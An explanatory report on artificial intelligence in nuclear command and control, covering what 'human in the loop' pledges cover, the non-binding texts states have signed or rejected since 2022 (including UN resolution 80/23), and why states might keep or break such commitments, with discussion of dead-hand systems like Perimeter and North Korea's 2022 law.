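# Why states would keep or break agreements on AI in nuclear command

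## What is a confidence-building agreement on AI and nuclear command?

States with nuclear weapons control them through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a system of sensors, command posts, communication links and people. The system detects an attack, informs the country's leaders, and authenticates and transmits their orders. Artificial intelligence could do part of that work, but several nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control over nuclear use. Such statements are confidence-building measures, which are steps such as declarations, notifications or hotlines that states take to reduce misperception between rivals without limiting their arsenals. None of the existing statements on AI and nuclear use is legally binding. What a state has promised depends on which parts of NC3 its statement covers.

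### From sensor to launch

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed, executable nuclear decisions. American planners hold it to an "always/never" standard: an order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one. The US version has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). China's is simpler and has less Cold War hardware, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, while India and Pakistan run more centralised structures under collective bodies. Every country keeps much of the detail secret, and the public record is mostly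 American. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that the different designs share the purpose of giving leaders timely warning and letting them carry out their nuclear plans. That takes six steps: detection, assessment, advice, decision, transmission and execution.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track its path. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 document of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The document defines detection as identifying a launch or similar event against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, and states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Machine learning, in which software derives its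 rules from data instead of following a programmer's explicit instructions, could serve as a filter at this stage. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such a filter for the US Space Force in 2024. The filter uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

Someone must then assess whether the event is an attack. In US practice, analysts use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. AI could merge those feeds with intelligence reports faster than analysts can, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for such technology. Agahi cautions that spotting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military context that the software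 may lack. Su and colleagues point out that AI also has few examples to learn from, because there have been so few nuclear crises.

At the advice step, staff turn the assessment into options. Software already calculates trajectories, impact points and the time remaining. Saltini and colleagues describe decision aids in US command centres that present options and their consequences under time pressure. AI could generate and rank the options, and reorder target lists as new intelligence comes in.

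In every known arrangement, the decision belongs to a national leader or a group of leaders. The order travels down a human chain of command, not through a button wired to the missiles, as Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Members of that chain are also supposed to stop any launch that lacks proper authority. Transmission means composing an authenticated message and getting it to the forces by landline, satellite, relay aircraft or, for submerged submarines, very-low-frequency radio. AI could help to route messages when an enemy is attacking the network. The crews who receive the order then execute it by launching the weapons. Automation could in principle replace some of them, but the US Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution".

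### Automated launch and decision support

Computers have been part of nuclear command since the 1950s, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) dates the use of AI in nuclear operations back decades. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would therefore cover tools that states have long relied on. Most of the debate is instead about what the machine does. In automated launch, a machine can start a nuclear launch without a new human order. In decision support, it filters warnings, assesses threats or proposes options, but a human still gives the order.

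The usual example of automated launch is a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automated one, called Perimeter. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre see a strategic logic in it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning if it is sure of retaliating anyway. The risk is that a malfunction could start a nuclear war that no human chose.

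Lin judges that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. But General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that it would use AI for decision support, "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop.

Experts disagree about how far the integration of AI into NC3 has gone. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. His view carries some weight because he is a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI was already under way. Their evidence is indirect. It consists of official statements and of partnerships between AI companies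 and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which concern research and testing, not command. Cotton's remarks, however, make it hard to accept Shanahan's claim that there is no evidence of intent. It is publicly known that the United States has announced the aim and that contractors have worked on components, but outsiders do not know what has entered service.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

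"Human in the loop" is the phrase officials use most often, and it can mean several things. In the narrowest sense, the promise covers only the final decision, which a human must make. The US and Chinese presidents chose this scope in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, where it promised a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That wording also covers the assessment and advice that precede a decision and the transmission and execution that follow it.

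Other phrases describe how much the human can do, wherever in the chain that person works. A human "on the loop" usually means someone who supervises a machine and can step in to stop it. "Meaningful human control" concerns whether the person has enough knowledge and authority to exercise judgement. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, states have spelled out some of what this requires, including the ability to restrict a system's tasks and targets, change its objectives and switch it off. Su and colleagues report that applying such principles to nuclear forces remains contentious. They also find that states share no definitions of these terms and have yet to say fully which "critical" actions must be left to humans.

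### A suspected launch

A hypothetical case shows how much an agreement's wording matters. Suppose a country uses AI only at the assessment and advice steps. An infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over a rival's territory, and a radar picks up a rising object. A model combines the two feeds with recent intelligence. Its output gives a 90 per cent probability of attack and omits the competing explanation, a satellite launch, because that scored low. Another model produces three options and ranks immediate retaliation first, because waiting would let incoming warheads destroy the country's missile silos. The president gets a one-page summary and has perhaps ten minutes to decide. She picks the first option, officers transmit the order, and the crews launch.

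A human gave the order, but software had selected nearly everything she knew at the time and removed the one explanation that might have stopped her.

Lin describes a more extreme case, in which no person works between the sensors and the leader, and concludes that even this technically keeps a human in the loop. He argues that the leader would struggle to judge the AI's recommendation because she has no other source of information and because people tend to defer to computers (automation bias). He cites a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live US warning computer. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates the data an attack would produce. Recognizing the mistake took someone who could look outside the data. This is a thought experiment, not a test of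 an actual system, but the reasoning applies to any error that enters the data before the model processes it.

Whether the country in the example has kept its promise depends on the text it signed and on who handled the sensor data before it reached the president.

| Arrangement | Promise covers only "the decision" | Promise also covers actions that inform and execute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts check the raw sensor data and can overrule the model | Kept | Kept |
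| Analysts see only the model's score and have seconds to object | Kept | Open to dispute |
| Nobody works between the sensors and the president | Kept | Broken, if assessment counts as "critical" |
| A machine launches without a fresh human order | Broken | Broken |

The hurried analyst's government could say in good faith that a human was in the loop during assessment, but a rival could reply that someone who can only press "confirm" controls nothing. A government may also fall short of a promise about "informing" without knowing it or deciding to break it. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional military systems, outside NC3, can shape what leaders see without their being aware of it.

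### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Horowitz and Scharre define confidence-building measures as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. They use Marie-France Desjardins's list of four types: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting military readiness and operations. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. In arms control, states forgo certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them. New START, for instance, limited the number of strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy.

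A human control commitment resembles both a confidence-building measure and arms control. Horowitz and Scharre class it as a confidence-building measure, and it takes no missile out of service. But like arms control, it would require states to give up a military option, in this case a "dead hand" that launches nuclear weapons automatically. How much a government gives up depends on whether it wanted that option.

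Agreements also vary in legal form. They range from treaties with some means of verification, through codes of conduct and joint statements of principle, to a single government's declaration about its own conduct. So far, all commitments to human control are political, meaning that a state gives its word without taking on a legal duty. Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

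### Breaking a promise that is not binding

States sign and usually ratify treaties, a serious breach gives the other parties legal grounds to respond, and arms control treaties commonly set a notice period for leaving. A political commitment has few of these features. A state may "sign" one by endorsing a declaration, submitting a joint paper, or agreeing on a sentence that two governments publish after a summit. It complies by acting as the text describes. It can breach the commitment openly, hide the breach, or defend it with a convenient reading of the text, as with the analyst and her "confirm" button. Withdrawal needs no procedure, so a new government can announce a different policy or simply stop repeating the old one, which leaves its rivals unsure whether the promise still holds.

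Compliance still matters because other states base their plans on it. If a government believes that its rival launches only on a human order, it may expect that a telephone call can still halt a crisis and see no need for an automated system of its own. If the rival has secretly automated its launches, both judgements are wrong, and the government will find out during a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre warn more generally that a country that holds back on military AI because it trusts others to follow a code is exposed if they cheat. They add that officials who want safeguards can cite public principles in arguments with their own bureaucracy.

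Horowitz and Scharre think states would risk little by agreeing to keep human control over nuclear launch. They reason that most states would sign only if the promise already matched how they make launch decisions, so one party's cheating would do the others relatively little harm. A state that wants human control for its own reasons can also adopt it without first checking on anyone else. They allow that a government that feels it needs an automated response might refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. The argument is persuasive for automated launch, since few governments appear to want it. It is weaker for promises about the actions that inform a launch decision, because armed forces do want faster machines for assessment and advice, and any meaningful promise there would require them to give something up.

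## What have states agreed so far, and why did some refuse?

Since 2022, governments have issued half a dozen non-binding texts on human control over nuclear weapons or on military AI in general, but none has the support of all nine nuclear-armed states. Several of those states have promised human control over nuclear weapons in one setting but declined to endorse the same promise in another, so their support depends partly on who drafted the text, where it was drafted, and how much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) it covers.

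### The texts from 2022 to 2026

The United States, Britain and France made the earliest and broadest pledge in July 2022, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the paper, the three governments promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, the same scope that the United States adopted in its nuclear policy review that year. They said this was already their long-standing policy. Russia and China did not join them. The conference ended in August without an agreed final document, and the pledge still covered only the three governments that had made it.

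The United States then sought wider support through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary rules on matters such as training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, which the State Department published in February 2023, repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. The version it opened for endorsement that November left that wording out. More than fifty states have therefore endorsed the declaration without making any specific promise about nuclear weapons. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

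The nuclear clause returned in September 2024 at the second international summit on military AI, in Seoul. About sixty states, including the United States and Britain, endorsed the summit's *Blueprint for Action*, which called for human control and involvement in the actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. China attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a declaration of principles for military AI. This time, neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

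China did accept a shorter statement, narrower than the Western pledge of 2022, in direct talks with Washington. The two countries met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Contacts about AI continued. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to declare, as the three Western governments had, that only humans would decide on nuclear use. American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva later that month. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published this statement in its own account of the meeting.

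Mexico began consultations on a United Nations resolution about AI in nuclear command in July 2025. On 30 October it presented a draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security for the General Assembly. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico assured the other delegations that the text created no new mechanism and had no budget consequences. The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

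The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming and "operationalizing" this control, and stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about how they do this, as far as national security allows.
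- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on its own agenda for the following session, in 2026.

Despite the word "demands", the resolution creates no legal duty. Its preamble, the opening part that gives its reasons, takes note of the sentence from Lima and of the broader pledge about informing and executing decisions. It attributes the broader pledge to France and Britain alone, although the United States also made it.

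On 19 October 2026, the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told the First Committee that his country wants humans to decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Press coverage does not make clear whether the committee then voted on a successor to resolution 80/23. In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

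### Why a government would sign

Governments rarely publish their reasons for making such promises, so outsiders have to infer them from the wording, the timing and the audience.

Rivals can share a fear of accidental war even when they agree on little else, because a launch on a false alarm would be a disaster for both. According to the preamble of resolution 80/23, AI could contribute to accidental war by distorting the picture on which leaders base their decisions, shortening the time they have to respond, or producing a false output that leads to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that worries about its rival's software benefits if the rival promises to keep humans in charge, and the simplest way to ask for that promise is to offer the same one.

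The promise also requires little change from most governments. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre expected states to sign mainly what they already practised, and events since then fit that expectation. The three Western governments described their pledge as existing policy. China accepted a sentence covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not endorse the Seoul text, which also covered the actions surrounding that decision. Beijing may also have stayed out because an American ally hosted the Seoul summit, but the pattern fits the idea that states avoid promises that might restrict their plans for decision support.

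A pledge can reassure allies and states without nuclear weapons as well as rivals, which may be why the three Western governments made their statement at an NPT conference. Many non-nuclear members of the treaty complain that the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm, and a nuclear power can promise them human control without giving up any warheads.

Reputation probably matters to India for a different reason. It has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so it has an interest in being seen as a responsible nuclear power. In the same October 2026 statement, Tewari reaffirmed India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first and its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

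Two governments may sometimes make a human control pledge mainly because it is something they can agree on. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, formal talks on nuclear arms control had lapsed a year earlier. They could still agree on a one-sentence pledge that required neither side to disclose or dismantle anything, and it gave both leaders a result to announce.

The Lima meeting also took place eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. An outgoing president who wants a policy to survive has reason to make it part of a public understanding with a foreign leader, because his successor would then have to disown it in front of that leader as well as at home. The effect is limited, however. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar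 one in 2025. The new administration had reversed the American position, but as far as the UN debates show, it has not disowned the sentence on nuclear use.

### Why the nuclear-armed states withheld support from resolution 80/23

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. According to the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French votes are the hardest to understand, because the resolution appears to call for what those three states had promised three years earlier.

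Mexico had already softened the draft during its consultations. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), held on 3 November. India explained its abstention at the same meeting. The reasons for the other governments in the table below come from a January 2026 summary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

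| State | Party to the 2022 statement or the Lima sentence? | Vote on 80/23 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Both | Against | The text does not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Britain and France | 2022 statement | Against | The same |
| China | Lima sentence | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Russia | Neither | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter first |
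| India | Neither | Abstained | Concepts are unsettled, AI may improve NC3, and a whole technology should not carry a stigma |
| Pakistan | Neither | Abstained | The text omits AI risks outside NC3 and differences between national practices |

The public record shows no objection from these governments to the principle that humans should decide whether to start a nuclear war. India said that humans would make that decision, then explained why it could not support the resolution. The resolution cites pledges by four of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. The record has gaps, however. Israel and North Korea explained their positions on other nuclear resolutions in the committee but did not mention this one. Russia's reported argument was about procedure, so its view of the substance is unclear.

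The complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits is accurate. Two long paragraphs of the preamble deal with dangers, including malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible). The only benefits it mentions concern disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a state has given up weapons. It does not mention that better software might help an analyst recognise a false alarm.

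Other governments made much the same complaint but did not vote against the text. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, though it said the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. If the text's treatment of AI's benefits had been their only objection, the United States, Britain and France could have abstained, as Japan and India did, or voted yes and stated their reservations, as Switzerland did.

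The scope of the resolution may have mattered more, although the RSIS summary does not list it among the Western reasons. In 2022 the three governments promised human involvement in "critical" actions and kept the right to judge which actions those were. The resolution has no such qualifier. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the command systems as a whole. A filter might, for example, discard thousands of flashes of sunlight from a satellite's data with no human looking at each one. A government could keep its 2022 pledge by classing the filter's work as not critical. To comply with the resolution, it would have to argue that occasional supervision of the filter amounts to control. Two governments came close to making this point in the committee. Switzerland said the text did not account for the specific nature of human control in the nuclear field, and India said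 that states lack a common understanding of some of the concepts.

Pakistan reportedly objected that states differ in how they manage their systems and how much they disclose. The resolution asks all of them to publish a policy and tell others how they are implementing it. This is a smaller step for the United States, which has already published a good deal about its nuclear command, control and communications, than for a country that relies on secrecy to protect a smaller arsenal.

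Russia objected to the forum, calling it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and no nuclear power can block a text. At the same session, India showed a similar preference on a separate subject, disarmament verification. It wanted a proposed expert group to consist of government experts, decide by consensus and come under the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva where any member can block a decision.

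The Trump administration had another reason to be wary of UN work on AI. In explaining its vote against the general resolution on military AI, the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the US vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that view. Klare may well be right, but the American statement was about the general resolution, and the argument cannot explain how Britain and France voted on the nuclear one. Neither country was among the five states that opposed the general resolution or the five that abstained on it.

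Britain does support some UN texts on nuclear weapons. It told the committee that it would vote for a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests and support a decision on a future treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Both matched its existing policy. The disarmament language in resolution 80/23 is not an obvious obstacle to British support either. The resolution describes human control as an interim measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and Britain's statement to the committee also spoke of "achieving a world without nuclear weapons".

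Mennesson and Harjani interpret the votes as an effort to stop a norm from forming. They argue that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how nuclear states should behave, and that four of the five nuclear powers in the NPT wanted to guard against that. This is an inference, since none of the governments gave it as a reason, but it explains the three Western votes better than the missing benefits do. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France wrote their own pledge, decided for themselves what "critical" meant and had no duty to report to anyone. Supporting Resolution 80/23 would have meant endorsing other states' wording, describing publicly how they were carrying it out, and returning to the subject a year later. Having voted against it, they can maintain that they never accepted those expectations, while their own pledge still stands. China also withheld support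 from the resolution, whose wording it had not negotiated, while keeping its commitment to an earlier sentence that it had.

### The Shenzhen declaration

In November 2026, a year after the First Committee's vote, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources as saying that China, Russia and the United States, the three largest nuclear powers, were negotiating an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed the story in Russia on 11 November. According to the sources, the three governments had spent several weeks trying to agree on an agenda for a meeting of their leaders, and had dropped the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of North Korea from the agenda.

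Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that drew on the same story and other press reports, added that the talks concerned rules to prevent automated decisions about using nuclear weapons. It described Moscow as cautious about formal restrictions on its command systems, because they could limit its military freedom of action. These accounts of the AI talks rely largely on one newspaper's anonymous sources. The governments had confirmed only that they were in contact about a meeting and what it might cover.

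Xi, Vladimir Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Xinhua published the full text of their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase the supply of refined petroleum products, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no reference to AI, human control or nuclear command.

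The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it, and the five nuclear powers in the NPT repeated it together in January 2022. The Arms Control Association notes that the declaration sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the declaration includes neither.

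The public accounts do not explain why there is no AI clause, or show whether negotiators drafted one and dropped it or never drafted one. The reports of Russian caution date from before the summit, so they are not evidence of how the talks ended.

In 2025 Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Three of them have now met at the highest level, reportedly after weeks of talks on the subject, and they published nothing about it. Russia has therefore still not joined any of the texts on human control described here, and the sentence from Lima is still the only such commitment that China and the United States share. The new dialogue on nuclear risks could take up AI, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it.

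## What would a state gain by breaking the commitment?

A state could break a commitment to human control in three ways. It could announce that a machine will launch its weapons under certain conditions, which might make its threats more believable. It could secretly install such a machine, which would help it retaliate after losing its leaders. Or it could keep a person in the chain of command who in practice approves whatever the software recommends, which saves time and staff. More governments appear to want these savings than either of the other benefits, and a state would get them even if nobody else knew about the practice.

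### Openly automating launch

A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in view of the other driver, can no longer swerve. Automated launch could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer takes no account of whether a launch is suicidal unless it is programmed to.

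How much a state gains depends on what it threatens to do and what is at stake. Most governments already believe that a nuclear power would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automation adds little credibility to that threat as long as someone survives to give the order. It could add more to a threat that a sane leader would hesitate to carry out, such as using nuclear weapons to keep conquered territory. Openly automating launch decisions is therefore most useful to a government with aggressive aims.

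Even then, people have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it. Leaders may dislike giving up that much personal control, so a rival has reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could support its claim by demonstrating the system, making public statements that would be embarrassing to retract, or telling the rival privately.

No state is known to have coerced a rival in this way, so researchers tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically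 if Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

Each citizen read one version, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The first group of citizens read a sentence saying that Putin or a computer, depending on the version, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two groups, which weakened the contrast between the versions and made the test harder.

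| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
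| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first group, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But between 42 and 47 per cent of that group supported military action whichever version they read.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because automation made them less willing to act but did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or they may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters if a machine was involved. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

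An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also reports the effect of making the threat explicit. The MPs had first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Replacing it with an explicit nuclear threat under his own control made them more reluctant to act by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. Most of the increase therefore came from the explicit threat, which any nuclear-armed leader can make without automation.

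These results are evidence that open automation could give a state some leverage, but they do not show how much it would get in a real crisis. The participants faced no danger, and few MPs are nuclear experts. The experiments used only one scenario, with one threatening country and one target. They measured only how the target reacts, so they cannot show whether a leader would accept the loss of control to gain that leverage. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' answers that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

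### Automating launch in secret

The leverage in the British experiments came from a system that everyone knew was switched on. A system cannot make a rival back down if the rival doesn't know it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a war because Moscow has not yet announced it.

A state that kept the system secret would still gain in two other ways. First, the system could retaliate if a surprise attack killed the leadership, although by then deterrence would have failed and retaliation would not save the country. Second, Horowitz and Scharre expect a leader who is sure of retaliating to be patient with unclear warnings of an attack, and that patience does not depend on what the rival knows.

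The Soviet Union seems to have valued such gains. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff, told *Wired* that the Perimeter system came online in 1985. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises the *Wired* article, Soviet leaders believed that Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war, and they wanted to be able to strike back even if an attack killed them. Perimeter became an open secret only in 1993, so for its first eight years it could have deterred the United States only to the extent that Washington suspected it existed.

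According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated Perimeter, it used a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear attack. If these indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

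In this account, someone had to switch the system on beforehand, and the officer in the bunker had to act afterwards. It is less clear how much freedom that officer had and how far the designers originally meant to automate the system. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki and therefore a weak source, describes a design that was at first fully automatic, with little or no human involvement. The page also attributes to Yarynich the claim that Perimeter protected against hasty decisions based on unverified information. That claim fits the reasoning about leaders who do not need to rush, but it comes from someone who helped develop the system.

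Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. In November 2018 the news agency Interfax-AVN reported that Russia had modernised it. The report was based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, who had led the rocket forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, more than twenty years earlier. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* provides an English translation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest only that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

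If Perimeter works as described, it would be hard to reconcile with a commitment to human control, though Russia has made no such commitment. A government that had promised only human control over "the decision" could argue that the officer in the bunker makes it. But he would have little information beyond the sensor readings and the loss of contact with Moscow.

### Ambiguity and private messages

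Perimeter's later history suggests that an automated system can be useful for deterrence even when it is partly secret. Since 1993 other governments have known of it mainly through former officers and have had to guess whether it is running, but a guess can be enough to change their behaviour.

Suppose a rival is considering a strike on a country's leadership. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of retaliation if people have to organise it and a 100 per cent chance if a machine does. If the rival suspects there is a one in five chance that the country has a hidden machine, it would put the overall chance of retaliation at 60 per cent. The suspicion would therefore raise the chance of retaliation it expects by ten percentage points, compared with fifty if the country announced the machine and the rival believed it.

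Schwartz and Horowitz think some governments might choose this middle course, much as the United States avoids saying what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. Ambiguity would create some of the fear while limiting the damage to the country's reputation and the risk of escalation. Their experiments did not test this, because the intelligence agencies in the scenario removed all doubt about whether the machine was on. The "ambiguous" threat in the earlier version of the study was vague about nuclear use, not about automation.

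A government could also privately tell only the rival's leader that it has broken the commitment. This might frighten the rival while allies and non-nuclear states still believe the government is keeping its public promise. But the rival could publish the message, and it might not believe a claim it has no good way to check.

Both approaches are harder for a state that has made a commitment. A hint only works if the rival doubts the promise, so the state loses some of the trust it signed to gain. A government that never signed can stay silent about its systems and let others worry. For states that value ambiguity, refusing to sign has fewer drawbacks than signing and cheating. This may help explain why Russia has stayed outside the existing texts, but that is an inference, and Russia's stated objections at the UN were about procedure.

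### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea has come closer than any other state to openly declaring automatic retaliation. A law it adopted in September 2022 keeps sole authority to use nuclear weapons with Kim Jong Un, but also sets out for the first time what happens if an attack endangers the command system. In that case a strike must follow "automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance", as translated in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. 19FortyFive, a defence website, considers this the most important new declaration in the law.

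"Automatically" need not refer to a machine. According to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda read the wording as a possible sign that a senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim were killed. On that reading, the law gives officers advance orders to retaliate but keeps them in the process.

Later changes to the constitution support Panda's reading, though some headlines suggest the opposite. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, relays a South Korean newspaper's report on amendments that North Korea passed in March 2026. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to a nuclear forces command, whose members he appoints. The word "automatically" comes from the nuclear law, not from Article 89. Reddy (2026), in *North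 Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reported that Pyongyang published the full text in November.

Bulin connects the amendments to the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an Israeli strike that February. Those events may well have alarmed Kim, but the automatic clause dates from 2022, when fear of losing the leadership was already driving North Korean policy.

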